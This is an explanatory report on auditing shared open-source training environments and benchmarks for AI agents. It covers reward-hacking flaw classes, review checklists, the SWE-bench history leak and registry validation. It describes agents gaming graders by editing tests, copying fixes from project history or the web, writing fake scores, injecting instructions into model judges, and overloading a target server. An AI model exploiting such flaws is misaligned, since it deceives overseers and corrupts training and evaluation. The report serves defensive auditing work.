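# Auditing shared open-source training environments for AI agents

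## What a shared training environment contains and how it spreads

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or click through websites, and chooses each step after reading the result of the last. Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The attempts take place in an environment, a package containing tasks, tools, the scoring program and an isolated computer to work on.

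Since 2025, companies and research groups have published thousands of environments that anyone can install. Auditing one means checking it before reuse for flaws its builders overlooked, such as an open route to the internet, permissions wider than the task needs, or a scoring program that accepts incorrect work.

Good environments are expensive to make, which is one reason to reuse them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical task. The interviewees consistently said that the most important quality was resistance to reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task.

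### One attempt at a coding task

Bug fixing is a good example because coding tasks are among the most plentiful. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained an open model of the same name partly on such tasks.

An attempt begins with the task, which here is a bug report from a project on GitHub, together with the project's code as it stood before the fix. The bug report serves as the written instruction. The training software starts a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the code and everything needed to run it. Prime Intellect keeps more than 20,000 prepared images for these sandboxes. The harness is the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model, its tools and the grader. Once the sandbox has started, the harness sends the model the instruction and a description of the tools, which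 in this environment run shell commands and edit files.

The model responds with a tool call, perhaps a search for the function named in the bug report. The harness runs the search in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model makes its next call. This can go on for up to 200 turns. Once the model submits its work, the grader runs the project's test suite and checks whether the right tests have changed from failing to passing. Such graders commonly also require that tests that passed before the edit still pass. The result becomes a numerical reward, which in most coding environments is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

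Training algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) turn rewards into learning by comparing several attempts at the same task. In the simplest form, attempt *i* out of *n* receives a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a credit of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The algorithm then makes the steps of the passing attempts a little more likely and those of the failing attempts a little less likely. The calculation doesn't depend on how an attempt earned its reward of 1, so if one of the two fixed the bug and the other altered the test, both get +0.75.

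Different people usually write the different parts:

| Part | In the bug-fixing example | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Bug report and the code before the fix | The project's users and developers supply the raw material; a dataset builder selects and packages it |
| Sandbox | Container image with the project installed | The dataset builder prepares the image; whoever runs the training supplies the machines and the network rules |
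| Tools | Running shell commands, editing files | The harness's author, or the dataset builder where a task needs special tools |
| Harness | The loop of up to 200 turns | Often an outside group: Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent all serve as harnesses |
| Grader | The project's tests and the script that turns their results into a score | The project's developers write the tests; the dataset builder writes the script |

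Some of these authors are language models. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects coding tasks in many programming languages, an agent works out how to install each project and run its tests, and a panel of language-model judges filters out unsound tasks. Simpler environments lack some of the parts. For example, a mathematics problem with a known answer needs no tools or sandbox.

This division of labour is now part of the software's design. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, a July 2026 rewrite of its library for building environments, separates the tasks and their scoring from the harness and from the machine that runs everything, so any set of tasks works with any compatible harness. This is convenient, but the person who writes a grader may never have seen the tools available to the agent it scores.

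### What counts as an unintended affordance

An unintended affordance is something an environment lets an agent do that the environment's designers did not mean to allow. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave two examples from coding tasks: the model searches for a published solution, or it looks at later versions of the project that already contain the fix. Both earn the reward. Other unintended affordances do not affect the score. For example, a sandbox with an open internet connection lets an agent contact outside servers whether or not this helps with the task.

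Designers decide what to allow with a particular setting in mind, so an affordance can appear when someone recombines sound parts for a different setting. *Scaling Agentic RL* (Prime Intellect, July 2026) describes this problem in two open sets of coding tasks. R2E-Gym ships its grading tests in a readable place inside the sandbox image, and Multi-SWE does the same with its grading scripts. Prime Intellect considers this a fine choice for the original harnesses, but in live training the agent can read whatever is in the container, including the grading material. The company now withholds those files until scoring.

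Reviewers can confuse an unintended affordance with a malicious package, but the two differ in intent and usually in whom they harm. An environment written in Python is code that the training software loads, so a hostile author could attack the trainer's machines before any agent acts. An affordance left by an honest author has no effect until an agent uses it, and it contains no hostile code for a malware scanner to find.

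A task that is merely too hard is a much milder problem. If every attempt scores 0, every credit in the formula above is also 0, so the model learns nothing and the attempts only waste computing. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. For the same reason, the INTELLECT-3 training run discarded attempts at problems that the model always failed or always solved. Such a filter doesn't protect against hacks and can even select for them. If the model cannot solve a task honestly but can cheat on it in one attempt out of twenty, the filter keeps the task because a 5% success rate looks usefully difficult, and the model is then rewarded only for cheating.

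Graders can also reject correct work. Coding tasks taken from GitHub use the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and Prime Intellect reports that these tests often check details such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that fixes the bug but differs on these details fails. This is a false negative, while a successful reward hack is a false positive. The same grader can produce both, and reducing one may increase the other, because a stricter test that blocks some reward hacks can also reject correct solutions its author did not foresee.

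### The routes of reuse

Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub on 27 August 2025, after a private trial with contributions from more than 30 researchers and companies. The launch post, *Environments Hub* (2025), presented it as a response to startups that sell environments exclusively to a few large labs. The Hub is a registry, a public site where people publish and install environments as Python packages. Each environment is a module that lists the software it depends on and is distributed as a wheel, Python's standard installable file. Under the original format of the verifiers library, a package contains a dataset of tasks, a method for running an attempt, reward functions and a function that loads the environment. Someone training a model can install an environment by name and start training on it without changing the training code.

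The Hub has grown quickly. In its first two months, Prime Intellect gathered more than 400 environments and tests through bounties and a residency, according to its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). By 10 February 2026, the company's *Introducing Lab* (2026) reported over 1,000 environments from more than 250 creators, with over 100,000 downloads. Its undated home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, gives a figure of 2,500 or more. These totals count packages, which vary greatly in size. The package used to train INTELLECT-3 in mathematics holds about 21,200 problems, which its builders took from four earlier open collections.

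Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, then announced OpenEnv on 23 October 2025 in Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). Its environments are containers that run as services. The training software connects over HTTP or WebSocket and sends standard requests to reset the environment, take an action or report the current state. The container can run on the trainer's own machines or on Hugging Face's servers. The project's command-line tool can publish an environment to Hugging Face and, according to the OpenEnv page there, copy another person's environment into the user's own account.

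In June 2026, control of OpenEnv passed to a committee of nine organisations, including Meta's PyTorch group, Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Hugging Face. The current documentation, Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, lists eleven members and still labels the software experimental. At the time of the handover, the project described itself in Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) as a layer for publishing and connecting environments that leaves the definition of rewards to others. An environment's conformance to OpenEnv is therefore no evidence about its grader.

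OpenEnv has no total that is directly comparable with the Hub's. Its curated catalogue, Hugging Face's *Environments*, has 35 entries and two community suites, but one suite contains 400 environments and one of the 35 entries contains 1,000 synthetic ones. Users also publish environments outside the catalogue.

Much reuse starts with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Prime Intellect's documentation calls training environments and agent tests "basically the same thing", since both consist of a dataset, a harness and scoring rules. SWE-bench, a test built from real GitHub bug reports, was the template for many training sets. SWE-Gym, one of the first open ones, offered 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a wider shift since then from tests towards large training collections.

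In July 2026, Prime Intellect released 23 outside task collections behind one interface. Together they contain about 365,000 tasks, including some 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 in computer terminal use and 137,600 in web search. The release's title calls these tasks environments. The company kept each collection's own scoring logic, so a test that accepted wrong work before would still do so unless validation removed it.

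That release includes Terminal-Bench 2, a test of 89 terminal tasks, in the same format as the terminal training sets. The format is Harbor, which *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes as now a common way to ship such tasks. OpenEnv's catalogue includes a wrapper for the same 89 tasks, so a mistake in a task's grader could reach a trainer through Harbor, verifiers or OpenEnv.

Large developers also share environments. According to the *Release Notes* for NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's environment library, the company published the environments it used to train its Nemotron 3 Super model and connected the library to verifiers and other outside collections. NVIDIA now lists more than 100 environments in NeMo Gym.

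### How one flaw reaches many models

R2E-Gym is an example of a collection that has been reused widely. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), the team behind the coding agent DeepSWE built its training set by filtering R2E-Gym down to about 4,500 problems. Prime Intellect adopted the R2E-Gym agent design and supported its task format when it trained INTELLECT-3, then made the collection available to everyone in July 2026. INTELLECT-3's environments also support the format of SWE-smith, which makes tasks by planting bugs in working code. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), by a separate group, also used SWE-smith for training. When one team repairs its copy of a collection, the other copies remain unchanged. Even so, this reuse doesn't show that a particular flaw damaged a particular model, because harnesses differ and some teams repair what they import.

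Paid environments also spread, and outsiders cannot trace the copies. Barber and Denain found that vendors sell these environments either exclusively to one lab or to several labs at once, and that exclusivity costs four to five times as much.

A flawed score in training changes the model, whereas a flawed score in a test can be fixed by correcting the grader and running the test again. Ghosh writes that reinforcement learning trains agents to do whatever is rewarded, and cites studies which found that flawed rewards teach shortcuts. Correcting the environment afterwards doesn't fix models that have already learned from it. The problem is also easy to miss during training, because the reward curve rises whether the model is learning the task or has found a shortcut.

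Training also gives a model far more chances than testing does to find a rare shortcut. In one small run that Senghaas and colleagues report, a model practised web research for 122 steps of 512 attempts each, about 62,000 in total. A shortcut found once in 10,000 attempts would appear about six times, and each time the algorithm would make it more probable. Testing a model five times on each of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks gives only 445 attempts, so the tester would most likely never see it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a study of flaws in agent benchmarks, observes that agents settle on the easiest path to a high score, whether that means solving the task or hacking it. Prime Intellect has seen reward hacks emerge in its own training runs and expects a model under this pressure to eventually find any remaining gap.

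Hacks can also reach models that never ran in the flawed environment. Developers save successful trajectories, the full records of attempts that earned the reward, and use them as worked examples to train other models. If the grader accepted a hack, the record of that attempt is saved as a success.

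## Known kinds of flaw and the checklists built from them

Reward hacks tend to exploit the same few weaknesses, so a reviewer can look for known kinds of flaw before any agent finds them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, published by Wang and colleagues in May 2026, sorts past incidents into eight classes. The paper covers benchmarks, but the classes apply equally to training environments. They are the basis for a checklist for human reviewers and for BenchJack, a system that uses AI agents to search for flaws.

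### Eight classes of flaw

Several of the classes concern the trust boundary, which separates what the agent can alter from what the grader or the host machine relies on. In a sound design, the agent cannot change anything that either of them relies on.

The most direct failure occurs when the agent and grader share the same space. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, applies the agent's changes and runs the tests in the same container. Before scoring, the harness restores the known test files but leaves any new files the agent has added, which can alter how the testing software reports its results. Restoring the test files does stop cruder attempts to change the results. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records of 498 of these tasks and found that five models had edited test files but gained nothing by it.

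Some environments include the answers with the task. For one part of NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, all 5,000 questions and answers are in the same public repository as the code. An agent that can read the repository can look up the answers without knowing anything about networks.

A harness may also rely on output that the agent can alter. In FrontierSWE, a small set of difficult programming tasks, the grader writes the reward to a file and the harness reads the score from there. The agent works in the same sandbox beforehand and can write to the file's folder, so the harness cannot distinguish a real score from one the agent left there.

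Graders can mishandle the answer itself. AgentBench, which collects tests from several settings, includes database tasks whose grader runs certain answers as code instead of reading them as text. This kind of flaw is especially serious because it lets an agent run code with the grader's permissions.

Injection into a model judge works similarly, but with words instead of code. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, uses a language model to score some answers. It pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins or ends, so an answer worded as instructions to the judge can influence the score.

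Two more classes are ordinary scoring mistakes. The first is weak string matching, which affects many other WebArena tasks. The grader only checks that the expected words appear somewhere in the answer, so a long answer that lists many likely values will often pass. The second is a gap in the scoring logic of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. If the score calculation crashes, the grader records no score, and later steps do not treat the missing score as a failure.

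The eighth class is excessive permissions. The container that handles AgentBench's database tasks runs with administrator rights and can reach the control channel of the host's container software, although comparing an answer with a database requires neither.

### Why harmless flaws matter in combination

Wang and colleagues observe that excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own. In AgentBench, though, they turn a scoring bug into a way onto the host machine, because the grader runs text written by the agent and the grader's container can control the host's other containers. A reviewer could miss this by checking only the permissions and assuming that nothing but the project's own scoring code runs in the container, with no reason to misuse them, or by checking only how the grader reads answers and expecting a wrong score at worst.

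The flaw in FrontierSWE also comes from combining two normal practices. It reads the score from a file, and it lets the agent write files in the sandbox where that file is kept. NetArena's published answers help an agent during an attempt only if the agent has a copy of the repository or a network connection to fetch one.

The parts of an environment often have different authors. Even if each author judges their own part correctly, a reviewer still has to examine the assembled environment, with the harness and network rules that the training run will use.

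### The Agent-Eval Checklist

In the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues turn the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 items in seven groups. They phrase the items as instructions to designers, but a reviewer can treat each as a yes-or-no question.

| Group | Items | Representative questions, in paraphrase | Class addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Does the grader run outside the agent's container? Are reference answers absent from the agent's files? Does the harness confirm that the scoring scripts are unchanged before running them? | Shared space; shipped answers; trust in alterable output |
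| Input handling | 4 | Does the grader treat the agent's answer as data and never as code? Does it check the answer's format first? | Agent-controlled code run by the grader |
| Judge robustness | 5 | Do clear markers separate the agent's text from the judge's instructions? Do fixed rules cross-check the judge where possible? | Injection into a model judge |
| Scoring robustness | 5 | Do short answers need an exact or nearly exact match? Do crashed tasks still count in the total? | Weak string matching |
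| Evaluation logic | 3 | Does every category of task go through the full scoring procedure? Does an agent that returns nothing score zero on every task? | Gaps in scoring logic |
| Sandbox permissions | 5 | Does the agent work without administrator rights? Can the sandbox reach only the internet hosts that the task needs? | Excessive permissions |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Has someone read the scoring code and asked, for each input, what would happen if the agent controlled it? Has someone tried to cheat the whole pipeline? | No single class |

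The items differ greatly in how much work they take. For the question about an agent that returns nothing, the reviewer submits an empty answer to every task, and any score above zero reveals a flaw. The container's settings usually show whether the agent has administrator rights. The two questions on adversarial testing are open-ended, and a reviewer could spend an hour or a month on them before answering yes.

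Coding tasks are hard to isolate fully because the tests have to run the agent's code. The checklist recommends copying the agent's work out of its sandbox before inspecting it, which leaves behind anything else the agent put there, but the code and the tests still run together in the new container. Where the agent and grader must share an environment, the checklist recommends using operating system permissions to enforce what each may read and write.

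### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

An earlier checklist addresses a different concern, that a benchmark's score may not measure what people think it does. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) based it on their experience of building benchmarks, good practice in existing benchmarks, and faults that others had reported. The one-page version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 questions in three parts.

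Ten questions concern task validity, which means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They include whether leftover data from one attempt is cleared before the next, whether the agent is fully isolated from the correct answers, and whether an automatic reference solver can complete every task. Another 20 concern outcome validity, or whether the grader correctly recognises success, and these vary with the type of grader. If the grader runs tests on program code, for example, the reviewer asks whether anyone has verified the tests and whether the builders measured the tests' quality, perhaps by the share of the code they exercise. The remaining 13 concern reporting, including whether the published results cover an agent that does nothing.

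This checklist puts more emphasis on graders that reject correct work than the Agent-Eval Checklist does. It includes questions about whether the grader accepts a right answer worded differently and whether every task is solvable. It covers security less thoroughly, with a general question about exploitable vulnerabilities but none about administrator rights or which internet hosts the sandbox can reach. An environment could satisfy every item and still give the agent far more access than the task requires.

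Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. The largest failure was in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password, so the agent could score 100% without doing the work.

In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader passes any attempt at them that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them all. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape or memory layout, which inflated the measured rate of correct code by about 31%.

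OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, instead underestimated performance. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by Daniel Kang, one of the checklist's authors, describes a plainer case of loose grading, in which WebArena accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes.

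The checklist also helped its authors repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities in web software. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database's log for a certain command, but a command can appear there without having run. This inflated success by 32.5%. The other fault emerged during trial runs, which were needed to answer the checklist's question about a reference solver. Agents passed suspiciously often when the task was to make a website contact a forbidden server. The grader only checked whether anything had contacted the server, and the agent could do so itself because it was on the same internal network. Closing that route reduced success rates by 10%.

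The checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, scores each benchmark on each part of the checklist by the percentage of applicable questions answered yes. These scores are a poor guide to whether an environment is safe to train on, because one serious flaw outweighs any number of yes answers. SWE-Lancer received 80 out of 100 for task validity even though a flaw allowed a perfect score without any work, because that flaw led to a no on only two of the ten questions.

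### The SWE-bench history leak

SWE-bench Verified lets us compare what both checklists should have caught with what reviewers saw. Its tasks come from projects that use Git, which stores a project's history as a series of commits, each recording a change. The developers' fix serves as the gold patch, the reference change known to solve the problem. Some container images still held commits from after the task's starting point, including the fix, so an agent could find the answer by searching the project's history.

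According to SWE-bench, human annotators had already checked all 500 of these tasks for clear descriptions, correct tests and enough information to find a solution. Those checks concern the written task and its grader, so they would not reveal what else was in the sandbox.

In Wang and colleagues' scheme, an answer left in an old project's history belongs with answers shipped with the task. The matching item in the Agent-Eval Checklist is about keeping reference answers out of the agent's files, but a reviewer looking only for a separate answer file could miss one in the history. The relevant question in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist is whether the agent is completely isolated from any information about the correct answer.

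Zhu and colleagues asked that question of SWE-bench Verified before users reported the leak, and answered yes. They wrote that the agent could not access the host's files or the correct answer. They also reported finding no vulnerabilities and gave the benchmark full marks for task validity. These were experienced reviewers with the right question on their checklist, and they still answered it incorrectly. Even SWE-bench's maintainers wrongly believed that their code hid the later commits.

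The maintainers then issued corrected images, but old copies stayed in use. In 2026 the developer IQuestLab announced that its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, reports that the company had used outdated images in which the model could read future commits. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The difference of 5.2 percentage points, equivalent to 26 of the 500 tasks, is only a rough measure of the leak's effect, since some of it may be chance variation between runs.

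How often agents use such a leak seems to vary widely. In its late-2025 search, CAISI found a few cases in which Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at later commits, but none in which it had seen the fix for its task. In a 2026 test, Cursor, a maker of coding tools, found that a newer Anthropic model, Opus 4.8 Max, took the fix from the project's history in 9% of trajectories and found it on the public web in 57%. The two studies used different models and methods, so they do not measure a trend, but they do show that a reviewer cannot dismiss a leak because earlier agents did not use it.

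To fix this, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the original bug report when it starts a container, and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Cursor also removed the history, and limited the network to an allowlist, the only destinations a sandbox may reach. Without the network restrictions, an agent could still have looked for the solution on the web.

Clues can remain even after a repository has been cleaned. Cursor describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The builders made the sandbox image after the developers had fixed the bug, and the image included an installed copy of jq. When the agent tried to reproduce the bug with that copy, the result was a hint that a fix already existed. Neither checklist mentions the versions of other software installed alongside the project, although the question about isolation might lead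 a careful reader to consider them.

### Evidence of use and agreement

There is little evidence that anyone beyond the authors uses these checklists regularly. Zhu and colleagues' website invites outsiders to submit assessments, but the checklist's own team wrote all ten listed there. One outside example is *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of whether agents can improve on published scientific machine-learning methods. Its appendix applies the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to the study's own benchmark. The authors report that they isolated the agent from the test data and had a separate agent calculate the scores with standard code, and they name the lack of a human baseline as their main gap. They also say that pilot runs exposed shortcuts, which they then closed. The disclosure is useful, but it is a two-paragraph self-assessment that does not go through the checklist question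 by question. No comparable outside use of the newer Agent-Eval Checklist has been found.

There also appears to be no published figure for how often two reviewers working separately would give the same answers. The assessments by Zhu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that reviewers would be consistent. They marked WebArena down on exploitable vulnerabilities because an agent that does nothing passes some of its tasks. τ-bench has the same weakness on a larger scale, yet they gave it a yes on the same question and noted that the evaluation process was secure.

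WebArena's model judge is another example. The main text of the paper criticises the benchmark for using the judge without validating its accuracy, but the detailed assessment awards the point because WebArena's developers had measured that accuracy. For SWE-bench Verified, the assessors answered yes to whether anyone had verified the tests, but explained that the benchmark's paper mentions no verification process. The answer was right because human annotators had checked the tests, but the explanation supports a no. Since one team's assessments were inconsistent in this way, separate teams would probably disagree with each other too.

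A "yes" on a checklist records what the reviewer believed, so its value depends on how the reviewer reached it. Others can repeat the empty-answer test and compare results, but they can check an answer based on reading the code only by reading it again. The faulty answer about SWE-bench's isolation gave a general reason and no test of what the history contained, while trial runs revealed the CVE-Bench flaw.

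A checklist can also miss some flaws. CAISI reported in December 2025 that several models had passed the grader in its own, partly private version of CVE-Bench without using the intended vulnerability. They caused the required effect on the target server in other ways, in one case by overloading it. It is unclear how many of the earlier fixes prompted by the checklist were in CAISI's version. By that December, CVE-Bench's developers had released another update to close loopholes, within months of the benchmark's published checklist review.

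Reviewing the 2,500 or more packages on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub with 30 questions each would require at least 75,000 answers. Some questions would need more than one answer per package. The Agent-Eval Checklist recommends auditing permissions for each task separately instead of setting one default for the whole package, and a single package can hold thousands of tasks.

Revising a benchmark can make earlier checklist answers obsolete. Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for later versions of the benchmarks they examined. The IQuest case shows the reverse problem, in which a review of the current version is correct but the user is running an old one. A completed checklist is therefore of little use unless it identifies the exact task files, container image and harness that the reviewer examined.

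## What public registries check before an environment is reused

A registry could save its users a lot of work by checking each environment once, at upload. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub and OpenEnv currently do little of this. Prime Intellect used to test every upload automatically but has stopped, and OpenEnv's upload command checks only for one settings file. Most published reviews are instructions or tools that users or authors have to apply themselves.

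### From upload to installation on the Environments Hub

To publish on the Hub, an author fills in a template with a description, a settings file that lists the version and the other software needed, and the environment's Python code. One command then packages and uploads these files. According to Prime Intellect, anyone can install the environment unless the author marks it private. An older guide on the documentation service Mintlify lists private as the default, so an author who follows it could publish an unfinished environment by accident.

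The Hub keeps earlier versions available when an author uploads a change under a new version number. A reviewer can therefore record which version they examined, but users can still install a version with a known flaw.

A version number doesn't always determine what code a user receives. Some environments depend on software in a Git repository instead of a package index. As a security measure, the installer uv blocks such dependencies when they arrive indirectly through a registry package. The Hub gets around this by extracting the repository addresses and passing them to uv as direct requirements. Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload Environment* includes an example that depends on the repository of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, without specifying a commit. Two people who install the same version of such an environment a month apart could get different code, even if the environment's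 author has changed nothing.

The Hub also labels some environments Legacy, meaning they use the older format of the verifiers library. Prime Intellect assigns the label based on the version of verifiers a package requires, and the author can override it. The label concerns compatibility, so an environment without it has not passed any extra review.

### The automatic tests and their removal

Prime Intellect's *Environment Actions* describes automatic tests that used to run on each upload. The Hub built the environment in a fresh container, installed the package and ran its tests. It then attached the result and a log to that version so that other users could see whether it had passed. The Mintlify guide lists three steps: a code style check, a check that the environment loads, and a short trial to confirm that attempts run to the end. Authors could choose the model, the number of tasks and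 the environment's settings for the trial. The guide's sample configuration uses five tasks with two attempts at each, on an easy setting.

A pass therefore showed that the package worked, but gave little evidence that its grader was accurate, because the trial did not compare the scores with the correct ones. The flawed benchmarks in the previous section would probably have passed, since they all ran well enough for researchers to use them.

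Still, the tests caught broken packages, and Prime Intellect encouraged users to rely on them. mcp.directory's *browse-environments* is a copy of the company's instructions for AI agents that help someone choose an environment. Under these instructions, agents keep only candidates whose latest tests passed, and favour Prime Intellect's own environments and those updated in the past two months or so. The instructions also include a trial run on five tasks and a warning not to rely on an author's description without one.

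Prime Intellect has removed the automatic tests. Its notice is undated but was probably posted after July 2026, because the same page calls the old verifiers format deprecated, and Prime Intellect still described that step as a future aim that month. The company gives no reason for the removal on that page and names no replacement. A user may now be the first person other than the author to run a package, which is a good reason to do the trial run on an isolated machine.

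### Human review of bounty work

People have also reviewed some environments by hand. In October 2025, Prime Intellect reported more than 400 environments and more than 80 reviewed implementations, or about one in five. The Hub has since grown to at least 2,500 environments, but the company does not appear to have published a newer count of reviewed ones.

Bounties ranged from $100 for a first-time builder's task to more than $5,000 for complex work, and Prime Intellect paid only for successful completion. For the larger bounties, an author who rebuilt an established benchmark had to reproduce its known scores for selected models.

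Comparing a copy's scores with the original's is a demanding test of whether the copy is faithful, because a mistake in the tasks or the grader would usually shift the scores. The comparison can't reveal a flaw in the original, since a faithful copy has the same flaw and gives the same inflated scores. An author who repaired the grader might even fail the test. In τ-bench, for example, if the grader stopped passing agents for doing nothing, weak agents would score below their published results.

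In the same announcement, Prime Intellect invited partners to help formalise its validation criteria, which suggests that reviewers had no settled standard at the time.

### Prime Intellect's review instructions

Prime Intellect also publishes a review procedure with the verifiers library as a "skill", a text file of instructions for a coding agent such as Claude Code. SkillsMP's *Review Environments* contains a copy. SkillsMP's *PrimeIntellect-ai* dates its collection of the library's skills to 30 May 2026.

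The reviewing agent first works out how the environment loads, runs and scores. It then installs the package, tries five tasks with a small model, follows the reward calculation through the code and tests any tools. The instructions list seven groups of criteria: correct rewards, self-containment, the new verifiers format, faithful ports, secret keys, performance and packaging.

Under the review instructions, reviewers should prefer explicit checks with predictable results, or a language-model judge, for rewards. They should flag any grader that relies on keywords or style unless someone has approved it. This would catch the weak string matching in WebArena. It could easily miss WebArena's other flaw, a judge that the agent's answer can influence, because the instructions allow model judges and don't cover how the judge receives the answer. Reviewers should also read the scoring code before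 treating a low reward as a bug, since the model may simply have failed. The instructions have no similar rule for surprisingly high rewards.

A self-contained environment starts and stops its own sandboxes and does not need a service that the user must set up first. A port of an existing benchmark should match the original's prompts, tool records and scoring exactly, which, as with the bounties, preserves any flaws in the original. The packaging rules cover names that no longer match after a move, and leftover files such as the results of the author's own trials. The rule on leftover files is probably there for tidiness, but it could also prevent correct answers from leaking, since saved results can contain them.

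The criterion for secret keys requires the reviewer to confirm that the environment checks on loading for the keys it needs, such as a password for a paid model service. A missing key then causes an immediate error instead of a failure halfway through training. The criterion does not cover whether the agent in training could read a key or what it could do with one.

The May 2026 text does not cover which internet hosts a sandbox can reach, or administrator rights and other permissions. The closest item requires the trained agent to call its model through an intermediary server that the *verifiers* library provides. This is meant to give the grader a record of the attempt, and does not restrict other connections. An older copy, mcp.directory's *review-environments*, has no network or permission items either. Between the two versions, Prime Intellect added criteria on the new format and on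 packaging. Brown (2026), in *verifiers 0.4.1*, lists six full releases of the library between July and November 2026, so the current instructions may differ.

The reporting rules are good. Each finding must include the file, the exact lines, the effect and a suggested fix. A reviewer who finds nothing must say so and list what remains untested. This is more useful than a "yes" on a checklist because readers can see where the review stopped. Prime Intellect does not appear to have published figures on how many flaws the procedure catches.

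### What OpenEnv validates

OpenEnv keeps most validation separate from publishing. Its validate command, documented in Hugging Face's *CLI*, works on either a folder or a running server. For a folder, it checks that the required files and dependencies are present and that the environment can start in the supported ways, including inside a container. For a running server, it tests the server against the OpenEnv interface and reports a pass or fail for each criterion.

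Neither test checks whether the grader scores attempts correctly. An environment that gave every attempt full marks could pass both tests if it returned the marks in the correct format.

The push command, which publishes an environment, checks only that the folder contains OpenEnv's settings file before building and uploading the package. Its listed steps do not include the validate command's fuller tests, so an environment's presence on the site is no evidence that it would pass them.

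One other command does include a safeguard. It converts environments from other formats, including Prime Intellect's, by copying their source code into a new OpenEnv package, leaving out compiled programs and common types of secret file, such as private keys. Hugging Face also advises authors to review the copied files before publishing. These steps reduce the risk of exposing the author's secrets, but the command also copies the original grader, including any flaws.

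### The RFC 008 proposal

A 2026 proposal, *RFC008 Environment auto validation* by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, would go much further by automatically testing environments submitted to Hugging Face. OpenEnv's contributors use RFCs, or requests for comments, to propose major changes. The three count more than 4,000 OpenEnv environments on Hugging Face and argue that it is increasingly hard to tell which are good enough for training. They consider an environment useful if it runs well at scale, lets a model learn, is secure and is not prone to reward hacking.

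The registries' detailed tests cover scale and learning much better than security and reward hacking. Ten of the 11 tests concern the container image and its accompanying information, such as its size, start-up time and labels.

Some of these ten tests would help with security. Two builds from the same source must produce identical images, which would let a reviewer confirm that an image matches its published code. Each image must carry a valid signature and a list of its software components, which help establish provenance. The final image must leave out build tools, Git data and test files. Checking for Git data could have exposed the history leak in SWE-bench Verified, although a strict ban would be awkward for tasks where the agent needs Git. No test covers which hosts the container can reach or what permissions it has.

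None of the tests check for reward hacking. The closest is a training run of about 500 steps, which must show that a known model gets a useful learning signal. An environment with an easy hack could still pass, because rewards also rise when a model learns to cheat. Someone would have to read the trajectories to tell whether the model had learned the task or the hack.

OpenEnv does not appear to have adopted the proposal. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed automatic validation among its plans for the coming months. The documentation for the validate and push commands includes none of the 11 tests.

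### rlenv-audit

Individual developers have published tools that test the reward directly, such as rlenv-audit for environments on Prime Intellect's Hub. According to the tool's PyPI page, *rlenv_audit*, a coding agent runs six checks and scores each out of 10, with a written reason.

The user names an environment and describes what they want to train. The agent checks that the environment loads and has the right structure, and that its tasks and reward suit the user's aim. If the user supplies a model, the tool runs it on about 20 tasks. The agent then measures how long the attempts take and looks for problems that the environment caused. If the user names other datasets, the agent searches for near copies of their questions, because training on a test's questions would inflate later scores on that test.

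The sixth check is the most relevant to reward hacking. The agent writes about 20 answers, including correct, wrong and borderline answers and some in unusual formats. It scores them with the environment's real reward function and compares each reward with the one it thinks the answer deserved. This can reveal false positives and false negatives. In a sample audit of school mathematics problems, the reward matched the agent's judgement on 18 of 20 answers. The agent also noted that the grader accepted only one answer format, so a model early in training could get no credit for correct work.

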